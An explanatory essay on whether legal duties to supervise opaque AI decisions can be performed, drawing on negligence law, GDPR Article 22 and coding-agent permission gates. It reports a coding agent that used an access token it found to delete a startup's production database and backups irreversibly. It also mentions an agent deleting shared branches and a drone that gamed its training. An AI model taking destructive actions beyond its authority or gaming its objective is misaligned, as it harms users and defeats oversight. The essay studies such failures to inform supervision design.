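# Can a duty to supervise AI decisions in real time apply when the decisions are opaque?

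## What do real-time supervision and opacity mean?

Banks, employers, hospitals and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or recommend decisions. Many laws and proposals respond with a supervision duty, which is a legal obligation to monitor a system's decisions and act when one needs to be stopped or changed. But most of these systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and often nobody, including the developer, can say why a particular input led to a particular decision. According to the argument from opacity, a duty to supervise such decisions is empty because the supervisor cannot tell good decisions from bad ones in time. The strength of this argument depends on what the supervisor is meant to do, when they are meant to do it, and what they cannot see.

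### Two decisions to supervise

A bank might use a learned model to score loan applications based on each applicant's income, debts and payment history. If the score falls below a cut-off, the bank's software drafts a refusal. Before the letter goes out, a loan officer opens the file and sees the application, the score and perhaps a short list of the factors that affected the score most. The letter could wait a day, but staffing may limit the officer to a few minutes per file. The officer can confirm the refusal, ask for more documents, pass the file to a senior colleague or, if the bank's rules allow it, grant the loan. The bank can reverse a wrong refusal weeks later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they hoped to buy.

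A coding agent works faster and can cause damage more directly. It is a program, built on a language model, that writes and runs commands on a computer to complete a task. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, when the agent is in manual mode and about to run a command that deletes data, the supervisor sees a short description of the command, its text and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The supervisor can answer yes, answer yes and stop the agent from asking about similar commands, or answer no. If they add a comment to a no, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working; otherwise, its turn ends. The agent waits for the answer, so in principle the supervisor can take as long as they like.

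The harm an AI's decision can cause varies widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file rates 0, deleting rows from a live production database that customers depend on rates 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company rates 10. The same post announced that an automated classifier, rather than a person, would review actions by default in new sessions on several subscription plans.

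If nothing pauses the agent, a supervisor may have almost no time to intervene. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The agent made a single call to the hosting company's interface, which, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, also wiped the backups and led to a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab explained on the blog of Railway, the hosting company, that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it on an old endpoint where deletions ran immediately and could not be undone. The same deletion made through Railway's dashboard would have been reversible for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported, and extended the 48-hour window to every deletion. This change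 did not make the model easier to understand, but it allowed a person who notices a deletion the next morning to reverse it.

### When supervision happens and what it covers

An organisation can supervise a system at four points: when designing it, when approving a decision before it takes effect, while watching the system run with the power to stop it, and when reviewing decisions afterwards. For example, the owner of a coding agent can write rules in advance that forbid certain commands. While the agent works, a user can approve or reject actions when prompted, or watch the session and add a rule, which in Claude Code applies from the agent's next action. Afterwards, someone can read the record of what changed.

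Real-time supervision means supervision before a decision takes effect, or while someone can still prevent its effect. It therefore covers both approving decisions and watching them, and how long it can last depends more on whether the decision can be reversed than on how much time has passed. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of banks, which stop some fraud as it happens and catch some later, but still in time to reverse the transaction. Similarly, if a deletion can be reversed for two days, its supervisor has two days to act. At the other extreme, Manheim and Homewood mention the electronics that meter fuel into a car engine, which act too fast for any person to step in.

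What a supervisor examines matters as much as when. A supervisor can examine one decision, a plan that covers many steps, or a stream of decisions. In per-decision supervision, someone or something examines each decision individually. In running-system supervision, someone watches the system's overall behaviour in use and can halt or limit it without examining each decision. The two can reveal different faults. A loan officer reading one refusal may find nothing wrong with it, while a colleague who tracks refusals across a month notices that applicants from one district fare much worse than others with similar incomes. But that colleague would miss the single applicant whose salary a clerk entered with a digit missing.

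Plans sit between the two, and people may treat them differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans put to them but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users have opinions about plans, but it does not prove that they review plans more carefully, since a plan leaves more room for disagreement and most single commands are routine. Users also choose to approve many actions at once. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent start a general-purpose interpreter such as Python without asking. An interpreter will run any program given to it, so a user who writes a rule to allow this one kind of command has approved in advance a class of actions that they have not seen.

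Manheim and Homewood instead use supervision as the umbrella term and split it into control and oversight. Control is operational, and people exercise it before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Examples include a programmed limit and a person who approves each action. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to management and policy. It works by detecting failures, repairing them and giving firms a reason to avoid the next one, through means such as appeals, accident reports and liability for damage. Manheim and Homewood also recognise an active form of oversight, often called a human on the loop, in which a person watches a system in real time and steps in. This blurs the distinction, because they accept that the person cannot prevent failures without some means of control.

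Real-time supervision includes both control exercised while a system runs and the active oversight that can trigger it. It excludes limits fixed at the design stage and review after harm has occurred. These distinctions matter legally because regulations use the term "human oversight" without specifying which of these activities it covers. Manheim and Homewood warn that such requirements may turn a vague idea into law.

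### What makes a decision opaque

Opacity here means a lack of usable access to the grounds on which a system reached a particular decision. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three of its causes: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the way learned models work at the scale where they are useful.

All three causes can affect the same loan decision. The provider (the organisation that developed the model or put it on the market) may keep the model's workings a trade secret from the deployer (the bank that uses it). The loan officer may be unable to read the code even if the provider hands it over. A statistician with full access may still find no explanation in the model of why the applicant was rejected. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A legislator can order disclosure, and a bank can train its officers or hire people with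 the right skills. Neither measure removes the third cause, so the argument from opacity rests mainly on it, although the other two may well hinder a supervisor more in practice.

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) shows where the third kind comes from, starting with a model that is easy to read. Suppose a program predicts how long people take to run a mile with the formula A × height + B × weight + C × age, and learns A, B and C from examples. C is the number of seconds the formula adds for each year of age, and it is the same for everybody.

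A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, called artificial neurons, to produce an answer. In a small network for loans, each unit j in a single middle layer multiplies each of the applicant's details by a weight and adds the results to get a sum z_j. It then applies a fixed curved function f to that sum. The score is the sum of all the units' outputs, each multiplied by a further weight v_j. Income enters each unit's sum with a different weight w_j, so the rate at which the score changes with income is the sum, over all the units, of v_j × f′(z_j) × w_j, where f′(z_j) is the slope of f at z_j. That slope also depends on everything else in the applicant's file, so the effect of income varies between applicants and can't be read from any single weight.

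Practical networks stack many such layers. Bathaee concludes that no single neuron encodes a distinct part of the decision, although a cluster of them may respond to something recognisable, such as an eye in a photograph. Bathaee describes how an older and simpler method, the support vector machine, can also be hard to understand. It sorts cases by finding the boundary that best separates two groups. With two variables the boundary is a line on a graph and with three it is a plane, but with a thousand nobody can picture it.

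Opaque systems differ in how much a supervisor can find out about their decisions. Bathaee, who wanted liability to vary with transparency and supervision, described these differences of degree using two idealised types. Nobody can determine how a strong black box reached a decision, which information was decisive or how the variables rank in importance, even by probing it afterwards. Probing a weak black box gives a loose ranking of the variables and an imprecise ability to predict what the system will do. Most loan models are presumably weak black boxes to anyone who can run them repeatedly, since an analyst can raise only the income figure and see whether the score crosses the cut-off.

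But the analyst has an afternoon to query the model and the right to do so, and the loan officer may have neither. The person looking at a deletion prompt is in an even worse position, because rerunning a coding agent with slightly different instructions takes time and may produce a completely different course of action. So the same system can be a weak black box to an investigator and close to a strong one to the person supervising it in real time.

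### Checking a decision without knowing its reasons

Some accounts of human control require people to understand how a system makes its decisions. In *Human-controllable AI*, a review of the idea of meaningful human control, Liu and Xu (2025) hold that people must have both this understanding and working means to correct the system. However, a supervisor can know how a system reached a result without knowing whether the result is right, and vice versa.

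An opaque process can produce an output that is easy to check. If a program finds the two prime factors of a very large number by a method nobody can follow, anyone can still multiply the factors and see whether they give the original number. Many of a coding agent's commands are similarly easy to check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* recounts an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a project's code) and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. A user who had meant only the copies on their own machine could have seen the mistake by reading the command, without knowing how the model arrived at it.

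A decision can also be transparent but hard to verify in real time. Bathaee imagines a university that ranks applicants by a fixed formula based on test scores, grades and the difficulty of the school, and admits the top tenth. A clerk could inspect every step and redo the arithmetic, but nobody can verify at the time of the decision whether a rejected applicant would have done better than an admitted one. The loan refusal has the same difficulty, and its model is also opaque. The officer can check whether the income figure is correct and whether the bank followed its own lending policy. But the bank will never observe whether the applicant would have repaid, because it did not lend the money.

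A supervisor can sometimes read an AI system's output, such as code, without being able to check it. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of code changes written by language models in complex systems is not meaningful, because even the systems' developers often do not understand what a change will do.

The PocketOS deletion is a simpler example of an uncheckable output. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that, according to the founder, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. A person shown the deletion command just before it ran would have needed to know this to see how bad the command was, and full insight into the model's reasoning might not have revealed it. Uncheckable outputs are therefore a problem for supervision even where opacity is not. Treating them as one problem overstates what greater transparency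 could achieve.

### Two senses of an empty duty

A supervision duty can be called empty in law if it sets nothing definite for anyone to perform or breach, or empty in practice if people perform it and catch nothing. A rule that a bank must ensure "appropriate oversight" of refusals, with "appropriate" left undefined, risks being empty in law, because nobody could say whether an officer who skims each file for thirty seconds has complied. A rule that a named officer must open and sign every refusal before the letter goes out is definite enough that a court could find a breach from the login records alone. But it would still be empty in practice if the officer signed everything, because it would protect no one.

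Manheim and Homewood cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell". They similarly describe a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided, which gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". Both phrases describe oversight that is ineffective in practice, but neither implies that the duty lacks legal content. A precisely defined procedure can still be ineffective, and a conscientious bank might catch many errors under a rule too vague for any court to enforce.

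Whether supervision has any effect in practice can be measured. Where nothing better is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a loan officer opens every refusal, recognises 5 in every 100 wrong ones, and gets 4 of those 5 overturned. The product is 1 × 0.05 × 0.8, so 4% of wrong refusals are corrected. If the officer recognised none of the wrong refusals, the product would be zero, however many files the officer opened.

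This figure should be read alongside the false alarm rate, the share of good decisions that a check wrongly stops. An officer who overturned a tenth of all refusals at random would score 10% on both, showing no ability to tell good decisions from bad. In its practical form, the argument from opacity implies that supervisors of opaque systems will do little better than chance, which experiments can test.

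The legal form calls for different evidence, about what statutes and courts require, but it sometimes overlaps with the practical form. Some legislators and regulators insist on meaningful review, which roughly means review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. A duty in those terms makes the practical requirement a legal one, so a bank whose officer could never have decided otherwise is in breach even if the officer signed every file. Opacity also matters more under such a duty, because compliance is impossible if nobody can have the necessary information.

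## Does opacity make a duty to supervise impossible to perform?

The argument from opacity has three premises:

1. A duty to supervise a decision has content only if the supervisor could recognise a bad decision in time and stop it.
2. Recognising a bad decision requires access to the grounds on which the system reached it.
3. An opaque system gives the supervisor no such access in time.

Together they imply that a duty to supervise an opaque system's decisions is empty. The loan officer who has to sign a refusal does not know why the score fell below the cut-off, so the officer cannot tell whether the reason was good and has no basis for overruling the refusal. On this view, a law that orders the officer to supervise the refusal requires little more than the officer's presence.

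The third premise is close to true by definition. Better explanations may make some systems less opaque, but the argument would then no longer apply to those systems. The dispute is therefore mostly about the first two premises. The first is ambiguous, because it could be about what a duty legally requires or about its practical effect.

### The burden of checking what nobody can see

The argument takes its strongest legal form in negligence law, which makes people who fail to take reasonable care compensate those they harm. American courts often judge what was reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who set it out in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose one scan in 10,000 leads to an injury costing $1 million, and a $20 check on each scan would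 prevent it. P × L is $100 per scan, which is more than the $20 burden, so a hospital that skips the check is negligent.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to a hospital that uses an AI tool to find tumours doctors would miss. B, the burden of precaution, includes the time and mental effort a clinician needs to verify the tool's output. But the tool may rely on correlations between pixels that are too faint for human eyes to register, in which case the clinician cannot verify the output by eye. Htin concludes that B "effectively approaches infinity", so either the calculation breaks down or the clinician is not negligent under it.

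Calling the burden "infinite" is imprecise. A clinician can always study the scan for another ten minutes at a finite cost, but doing so may change nothing. It is more accurate to compare B with how much the precaution reduces expected loss. If the $20 check prevented only one in ten of the injuries, it would be worth $10 per scan, and the hospital could reasonably skip it. If it prevented none, the hospital could skip it at any price. This comparison reaches the same result as Htin's without assuming an infinite burden.

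A clinician can check an opaque tool's output by means other than looking at the scan. When the tool reports a tumour, the clinician can order a biopsy, which may settle whether the patient has cancer without revealing what the tool detected. When the tool reports a clear scan, there may be nothing to biopsy, and the hospital cannot run every other test on every healthy patient. The clinician may therefore be well able to catch the tool's false alarms but almost unable to catch the tumours it misses.

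Htin draws a different conclusion about statutes. A regulator who orders operators to do something they cannot reliably do is in effect ordering a breach, because they violate the statute merely by running the system. The impossible duty in negligence law resembles an empty duty because nobody breaches it. The statutory duty, which every operator breaches, is definite enough for a court to enforce, and it would work much like a ban on the system.

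Htin expects that courts unable to define B, the burden of precaution, may reason backwards from the accident and assume that because harm occurred, someone must have omitted a precaution. This is a more serious threat to the duty's legal content, because a hospital could lose a lawsuit without ever having been able to find out what it should have done. Htin proposes replacing the undefined burden with processes that a court can verify, through three duties divided between developers and deployers.

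### When the user cannot tell which output is wrong

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that a person can breach a duty of care only if some level of care would have prevented the harm, and that this condition often fails for tools that help people make decisions. The paper distinguishes two kinds of AI. Some systems copy a human ability, such as recognising a bus in the road, and a person watching can see when they get it wrong. Others find patterns that people cannot, and their users may have no way to spot an error until it causes harm.

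Sometimes a supervisor has no independent standard for judging the system's output. Selbst describes security software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it. If intruders were already inside the network when the software learned, it classes their activity as normal, and a technician has nothing outside the software to check that against. A personalised medical treatment poses a similar problem even after the outcome is known. If the patient gets worse, nobody can rerun the illness with the standard treatment to find out whether the recommendation was a mistake.

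A doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from an opaque AI tool has no principled basis for accepting or rejecting it. Selbst therefore ties reasonableness to the earlier decision to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, a court applying negligence law cannot hold the doctor liable for missing an error that no human could detect, so the injured patient goes uncompensated unless the court applies strict liability instead, which requires no fault.

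Writers on AI and tort law often describe this as a problem of foreseeability, which Selbst defines more precisely. Courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, the particular risk or the person harmed, and users of decision tools usually can. They know, for example, that a faulty diagnostic tool may lead to a wrong diagnosis and harm the patient. But they cannot foresee which output will be wrong. Observers had a similar difficulty in 2016, when the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, but they could not tell that while the game was going on.

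Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, replies that negligence law never required such precise foresight. A deployer knows that an AI agent will sometimes make errors and knows roughly what damage they could do, so relying on the agent is a risk like any other. Herbosch applies the Hand formula to that reliance, asking whether the burden of more training or oversight would be out of proportion to the improvement. A careful deployer can still use an agent that errs, just as a careful doctor can still lose a patient. Where nobody can oversee individual outputs, the question becomes whether it was reasonable to adopt the agent and keep using it.

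Selbst and Herbosch disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that a user may be unable to pick out the wrong output, and both then look to the decision to use the system. Selbst concludes that this leaves a gap in compensation, while Herbosch sees an ordinary application of negligence law. Herbosch also considers the decision to keep using the system, which matters more for supervision. A bank can keep its reliance on a loan model reasonable only by finding out how well the model performs, which gives it definite tasks month after month. But this is running-system supervision, and it does not help a loan officer decide whether to sign a particular refusal.

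### Can the law require what people cannot do?

The first premise makes a duty to supervise depend on what the supervisor can do, but courts do not always accept that condition. Selbst points to what tort scholars call pockets of strict liability within negligence law. Courts hold a clumsy or inexperienced person to the standard of a reasonably careful one, even if that person could never have met it. They also treat a momentary lapse of attention as negligent, even though nobody can stay attentive for years without a lapse.

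A defender of the argument could reply that most people can meet these standards most of the time, whereas no clinician can ever see what the tumour tool detects. Selbst similarly worries that the law tolerates cases where people cannot meet the standard because they are exceptions, and that AI may make them the rule. This reply is persuasive for negligence, where judges decide what is reasonable. It is weaker for statutes, because a court can enforce a procedure that a legislature has set, such as a waiting period, even if the procedure catches no errors.

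Supervisors can perform some useful duties without recognising bad decisions. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, considers whether gates, the points where an agent must stop for confirmation, are triggered at legally important boundaries, such as large financial commitments and irreversible effects on live systems. A supervisor who must hold every irreversible deletion for a day needs only to recognise a deletion. That rule would have covered the deletion of the PocketOS database, whatever the agent's reasons. Somebody must still decide after the day is over whether to let the deletion proceed, but by then they have had time to check the backups or ask the database's owner. The position of the gate matters because, according to the same paper, a single permission prompt at setup does little once an agent is acting over long periods.

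The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about legal content, but much more plausible as a claim about practical effect, with two adjustments. The supervisor needs to recognise only enough bad decisions to justify the cost and the false alarms. The supervisor may also stop a whole class of decisions first and look for the bad ones afterwards.

### Who answers for relying on a black box?

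Bathaee proposes that liability should vary with how transparent an AI system is and how closely people supervise it, and sorts cases into four quadrants on that basis. The proposal responds to a problem with legal tests of intent and causation. Tests of intent concern what a defendant meant or knew, and tests of causation often concern what harm the defendant could have foreseen. Both rely on evidence of human conduct, which may be missing if a black box made the decision.

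One of Bathaee's own examples is a lender that uses AI to value houses as security for mortgages, which it then packages and sells to investors. An investor who relied on an inaccurate valuation loses money and sues. (Tort law generally does not regulate lending decisions themselves, as Selbst notes, so an applicant whom the lender refused would usually need a different kind of claim.)

Suppose first that the model is transparent and an employee reviews each valuation. For example, the employee can trace a figure to the floor area and the prices of nearby houses. A court can establish intent from the usual testimony and documents, and by examining how the model works. If the model plainly left out flood damage and the employee approved the figure anyway, the investor has good evidence of what the lender knew.

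If the employee reviews each valuation but the model is a black box, a court would instead ask whether the lender was justified in relying on the model. Bathaee suggests that the lender may have acted unreasonably if it ignored an unreasonable result or apparent bias in the input data, or failed to set up adequate testing and safeguards. Continuing to rely on a model that may be flawed could even be evidence of wilful blindness. Under the US Supreme Court's definition, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it.

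In the quadrant with a transparent model and less supervision, the lender lets the model value houses without reviewing each valuation. Bathaee borrows from agency law, which governs people who act through others, and asks whether the lender took reasonable care in designing, testing, constraining and monitoring the model. Because the model is transparent, knowing how it works can help prove or disprove that the lender did. Bathaee calls this system "autonomous but supervised", which fits a lender that watches the overall pattern of valuations but does not approve them individually.

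Finally, a black box may value houses with little or no supervision. A court would then ask whether the lender should have deployed it at all, and the lender bears the risks of its opacity, including harms it neither intended nor foresaw. The test would be whether harm was a foreseeable result of letting a black box operate alone, not whether the lender could have predicted this particular bad valuation. Where the system could do grave damage to others, as in surgery, Bathaee would go further and make the user liable for the system's acts much as an employer is for an employee's.

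Opacity does not excuse the lender in either black-box quadrant. It changes the question from whether the employee should have noticed one wrong valuation to whether the lender should have relied on valuations produced this way. A court can answer that from test results, known error rates and the lender's response to complaints, without knowing how the model reached any single valuation.

It is less clear that the scheme explains how anyone could supervise a black box. Bathaee thinks supervised AI poses few difficulties because the human who consults it ultimately makes the decision. That is fair for a transparent model, since the employee can see how it reached its figure, but for a black box this reasoning partly assumes what the argument from opacity denies. The checks Bathaee mentions, for strange results and biased inputs, can be done without knowing the model's grounds, but they would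 not catch a plausible but wrong valuation.

The scheme also needs a way to tell supervised systems from unsupervised ones, but Bathaee refers only to the degree of human involvement and oversight. Suppose the lender hires someone to open every valuation and click "approve". If a court counts that person as a supervisor, the lender moves from the quadrant where it bears the risks of opacity to the one where the investor must show that the lender's reliance was unjustified. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not always prevent this, because an employee who looks hard and sees nothing has not avoided learning anything. The court would have to ask whether the employee could have detected bad valuations, which is the capacity in dispute. The scheme is therefore a better guide to who should be liable when supervision fails than to whether supervision can succeed.

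### Duties that never required insight into another mind

People have long had legal duties to supervise other people, whose minds they cannot inspect. This counts against the second premise, that recognising a bad decision requires access to its grounds.

Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an employer is liable for harm if it was negligent in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the person who caused it. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, illustrates the rule with a pizza driver who always drives blindfolded for the thrill of it. An employer who knows about the blindfold is liable when the driver hits a car, even if the employer doesn't understand the driver's motive.

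*The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc.* shows what counts as a warning. In 2023 Judge Cannataro held for New York's highest court that a charity could pursue a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee, Andrew Caspersen. According to the charity's allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, Caspersen diverted an $8.1 million fee that a client owed the bank and lost it trading securities. When back-office staff asked about the missing fee, he said the client would pay it after a second, smaller closing of the deal. The staff should have known there was no such closing, but nobody followed up. The next month he approached the charity with a fictitious investment, and it eventually sent him $25 million.

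The claim required the employer to have notice of the employee's tendency towards the kind of conduct that caused the harm, and the ability and opportunity to control him. Cannataro held that Caspersen's heavy drinking and obsessive trading at work were not enough, because neither suggested dishonesty. The missing fee and the implausible answer were enough for the claim to proceed. An employer that has reason to know of such facts cannot avoid liability by ignoring them. The bank had no access to Caspersen's thoughts, but its staff could have compared his answer with what they knew of the deal.

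But this duty depends on notice, so it is narrower than a duty to catch every bad decision. The charity's claim relied on warning signs that came before the fraud against it. The first diversion of money might have given the bank no reason to suspect anything. Similarly, a deployer that learns of suspicious outputs from an AI system and keeps using it unchanged can breach a duty of supervision, even if nobody could have identified the first bad output.

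Company directors are even further from the decisions they oversee. Under the Caremark line of cases in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks, or if they consciously ignore what it reports. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pierluigi Matera considers boards that use AI to detect fraud or breaches of regulation. He argues that directors need not understand how a model works, but must make a good-faith effort to have people validate and supervise it. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, but they may be liable if they consciously ignore signs that the monitoring system itself is failing, such as a falling number of alerts while regulators and whistleblowers are reporting trouble.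 Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* adds another sign, which is the number of alerts staying steady without explanation.

Caremark shows that a duty to oversee an opaque system can be definite, but it offers little support for supervising individual decisions. Liability requires bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, and a board may meet only a few times a year. Claimants have also begun to sue AI developers directly over monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate monitoring. To prove this, the claimants would have to show what monitoring was adequate and what OpenAI did, but not necessarily why a model took any particular action.

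Lawyers offer a closer parallel, because they must check individual pieces of work before using them. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the English Court of Appeal held that staff who are not authorised to conduct litigation may carry out tasks within it for an authorised lawyer, provided the lawyer keeps responsibility for the work and arranges proper direction, supervision and control. Courts have been stricter about citations to cases that AI systems invented, treating them as professional failures by the lawyer who presented them, whatever their origin. Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, discusses both points in a 2026 Law Society Gazette article and concludes that lawyers have an obligation to verify, not merely to supervise.

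A lawyer can look up a cited case, find that it does not exist and remove it before filing the document, without knowing why the model produced it. This is a clear counterexample to the second premise. The duty applies to each citation in real time, and a breach is easy to prove.

Datoo nevertheless insists that nobody can meaningfully oversee a system they do not understand. The two positions are compatible if "understand" means knowing how a system tends to fail. Lawyers need to know that language models invent cases, or they may not think to check a citation, but they do not need to know how the model produced it. They can verify the citation because law reports provide an independent record. If an AI system recommends settling a claim, the lawyer can check the facts and deadlines behind the advice but has no record to show whether settling is the better choice. Herbosch accepts that where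 a deployer cannot make an independent assessment, the quality of supervision depends on how good the system's explanations are.

A supervisor who can see the grounds for a decision may still be unable to judge it. Selbst discusses a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, probably because those patients sought and received treatment sooner, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent vulnerable people home. The researchers could spot the problem because they had built the model to be interpretable and doctors know that asthma affects breathing. Selbst argues that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors could have read the pattern just as easily but would not have known whether to believe it.

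### Are employees really comparable?

Defenders of the argument can reply that human minds, though we cannot inspect them directly, are far from opaque in the relevant sense. Bathaee notes that people can be cross-examined and that they leave emails and memos from which a court can infer what they knew. Courts also interpret conduct using assumptions about how people usually behave. But an AI system may act on patterns that people cannot perceive, and Bathaee compares understanding it to understanding another intelligent species.

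Under agency law, human agents owe their employer loyalty and must disclose relevant facts. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty, and identifies a similar gap for disclosure. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports the legal scholar Kolt's point that it is difficult to determine what an AI agent knows or ought to know. An employer can tell staff to report anything unusual and expect most of them to recognise it, but the deployer of an AI agent has less reason to expect this of the agent.

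The ability to ask questions is probably the least important of these differences for real-time supervision. Caspersen's employer questioned him, and he lied. His answer was useful only because the staff could have checked it against the facts of the deal, and a supervisor can likewise treat an AI system's account of itself as a claim to check. Questioning helps more afterwards, when an investigator has time to compare several people's stories.

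Shared motives matter more. A shop manager knows that cashiers may be tempted to steal and so counts the till. Light supervision works partly because most employees also want to keep their jobs and avoid hurting customers, and so catch many of their own mistakes before a supervisor would. A deployer that supervised an AI agent just as lightly would be assuming that the agent takes similar care.

Unfamiliar errors are even harder to plan for. Selbst describes how researchers trained a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned to leave the circle as the quickest way to the centre. Few supervisors would have thought to guard against that. But Selbst tells the story partly to reassure. If the system had only advised a human pilot, the pilot would have seen that flying out of the circle made no sense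 and ignored the advice. A supervisor can therefore sometimes recognise an error even when its cause is unfamiliar.

People can also learn to recognize a tool's strange errors through experience. Selbst cites a study of a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at Duke University's hospitals, where staff developed new expertise and intuitions about the tool over time. Deployers can run a model on thousands of old cases before it handles a live one, which no employer can do with a person. This advantage shrinks if the provider keeps changing the model, since last year's errors may be a poor guide to this year's version.

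So employees, boards and lawyers are good precedents for a duty to act on warning signs and to verify whatever an independent record can confirm, but poor ones for a duty to catch an isolated error that looks like a sound decision. If a loan applicant's details are correct, the score is plausible and the model has shown no sign of trouble, the loan officer has nothing outside the model to check the refusal against, so the second premise still holds in that case.

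## What do laws that put a person behind each decision require?

Several laws call for a person, like the loan officer, to supervise each decision that can change someone's life, whether or not anybody can explain how the system reached it. The most influential is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The article does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops counting as automated. Courts and regulators have had to work that out, and newer laws in Britain and the United States set their own standards.

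### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic forum on constitutional law, this right applies only when there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious enough effect. The harder disputes are over what counts as a decision and what "solely" means.

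The EU Court of Justice reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, although the article's wording suggests a right that people have to claim. A bank can therefore breach Article 22 even if the applicant has never heard of it.

An organisation may still automate a decision completely if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

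A bank can therefore bring in a human reviewer before or after it refuses an applicant. To stay outside the prohibition, it needs someone to take part before the refusal goes out. If it relies on an exception, it can let the software refuse people and provide a reviewer only when an applicant asks for one. Review before the refusal is real-time supervision, but later review qualifies only if the reviewer can still prevent the harm, for instance because the house the applicant wants is still on the market.

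In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators explained what the earlier kind of involvement requires. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under this test, an officer who could never grant a loan has not taken part in the decision, so the refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies.

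### When the score is already the decision

Banks often buy credit scores from an agency, which makes it unclear whether the bank or the agency made the decision on a loan. The EU Court of Justice faced this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. On one view, SCHUFA had merely supplied information and the bank had made the decision.

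The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a finding, reported in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that people could otherwise circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in protection. Without this ruling, the bank would have owed OQ an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA weighed the data, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed her nothing.

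This ruling makes it harder to disguise an automated decision by having a person sign it. But it does not specify how often a lender must depart from the scores before it no longer draws strongly on them. If a lender follows the score in 97% of cases, that percentage alone does not show whether its officers never look at anything else or look carefully and usually agree.

Later decisions have nevertheless followed the same approach. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* lists several, including an Austrian ruling in September 2025 that certain automated credit indicators were unlawful, and a Berlin judgment in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

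On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on how automated credit assessments must be explained. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of such an assessment. The court held that whoever is responsible for the assessment has to explain how it was actually carried out, in enough detail for the customer to see which of their data were used and how those data affected the result. Providing the algorithm or a description of every computational step would not be enough, because few people could understand either.

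The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. A bank could tell an applicant, for example, that her score would have cleared the cut-off if her income had been €4,000 higher. This kind of explanation is possible for what Bathaee calls a weak black box, which an analyst can probe from outside. The explanation may still not accurately reflect how the model produced the result.

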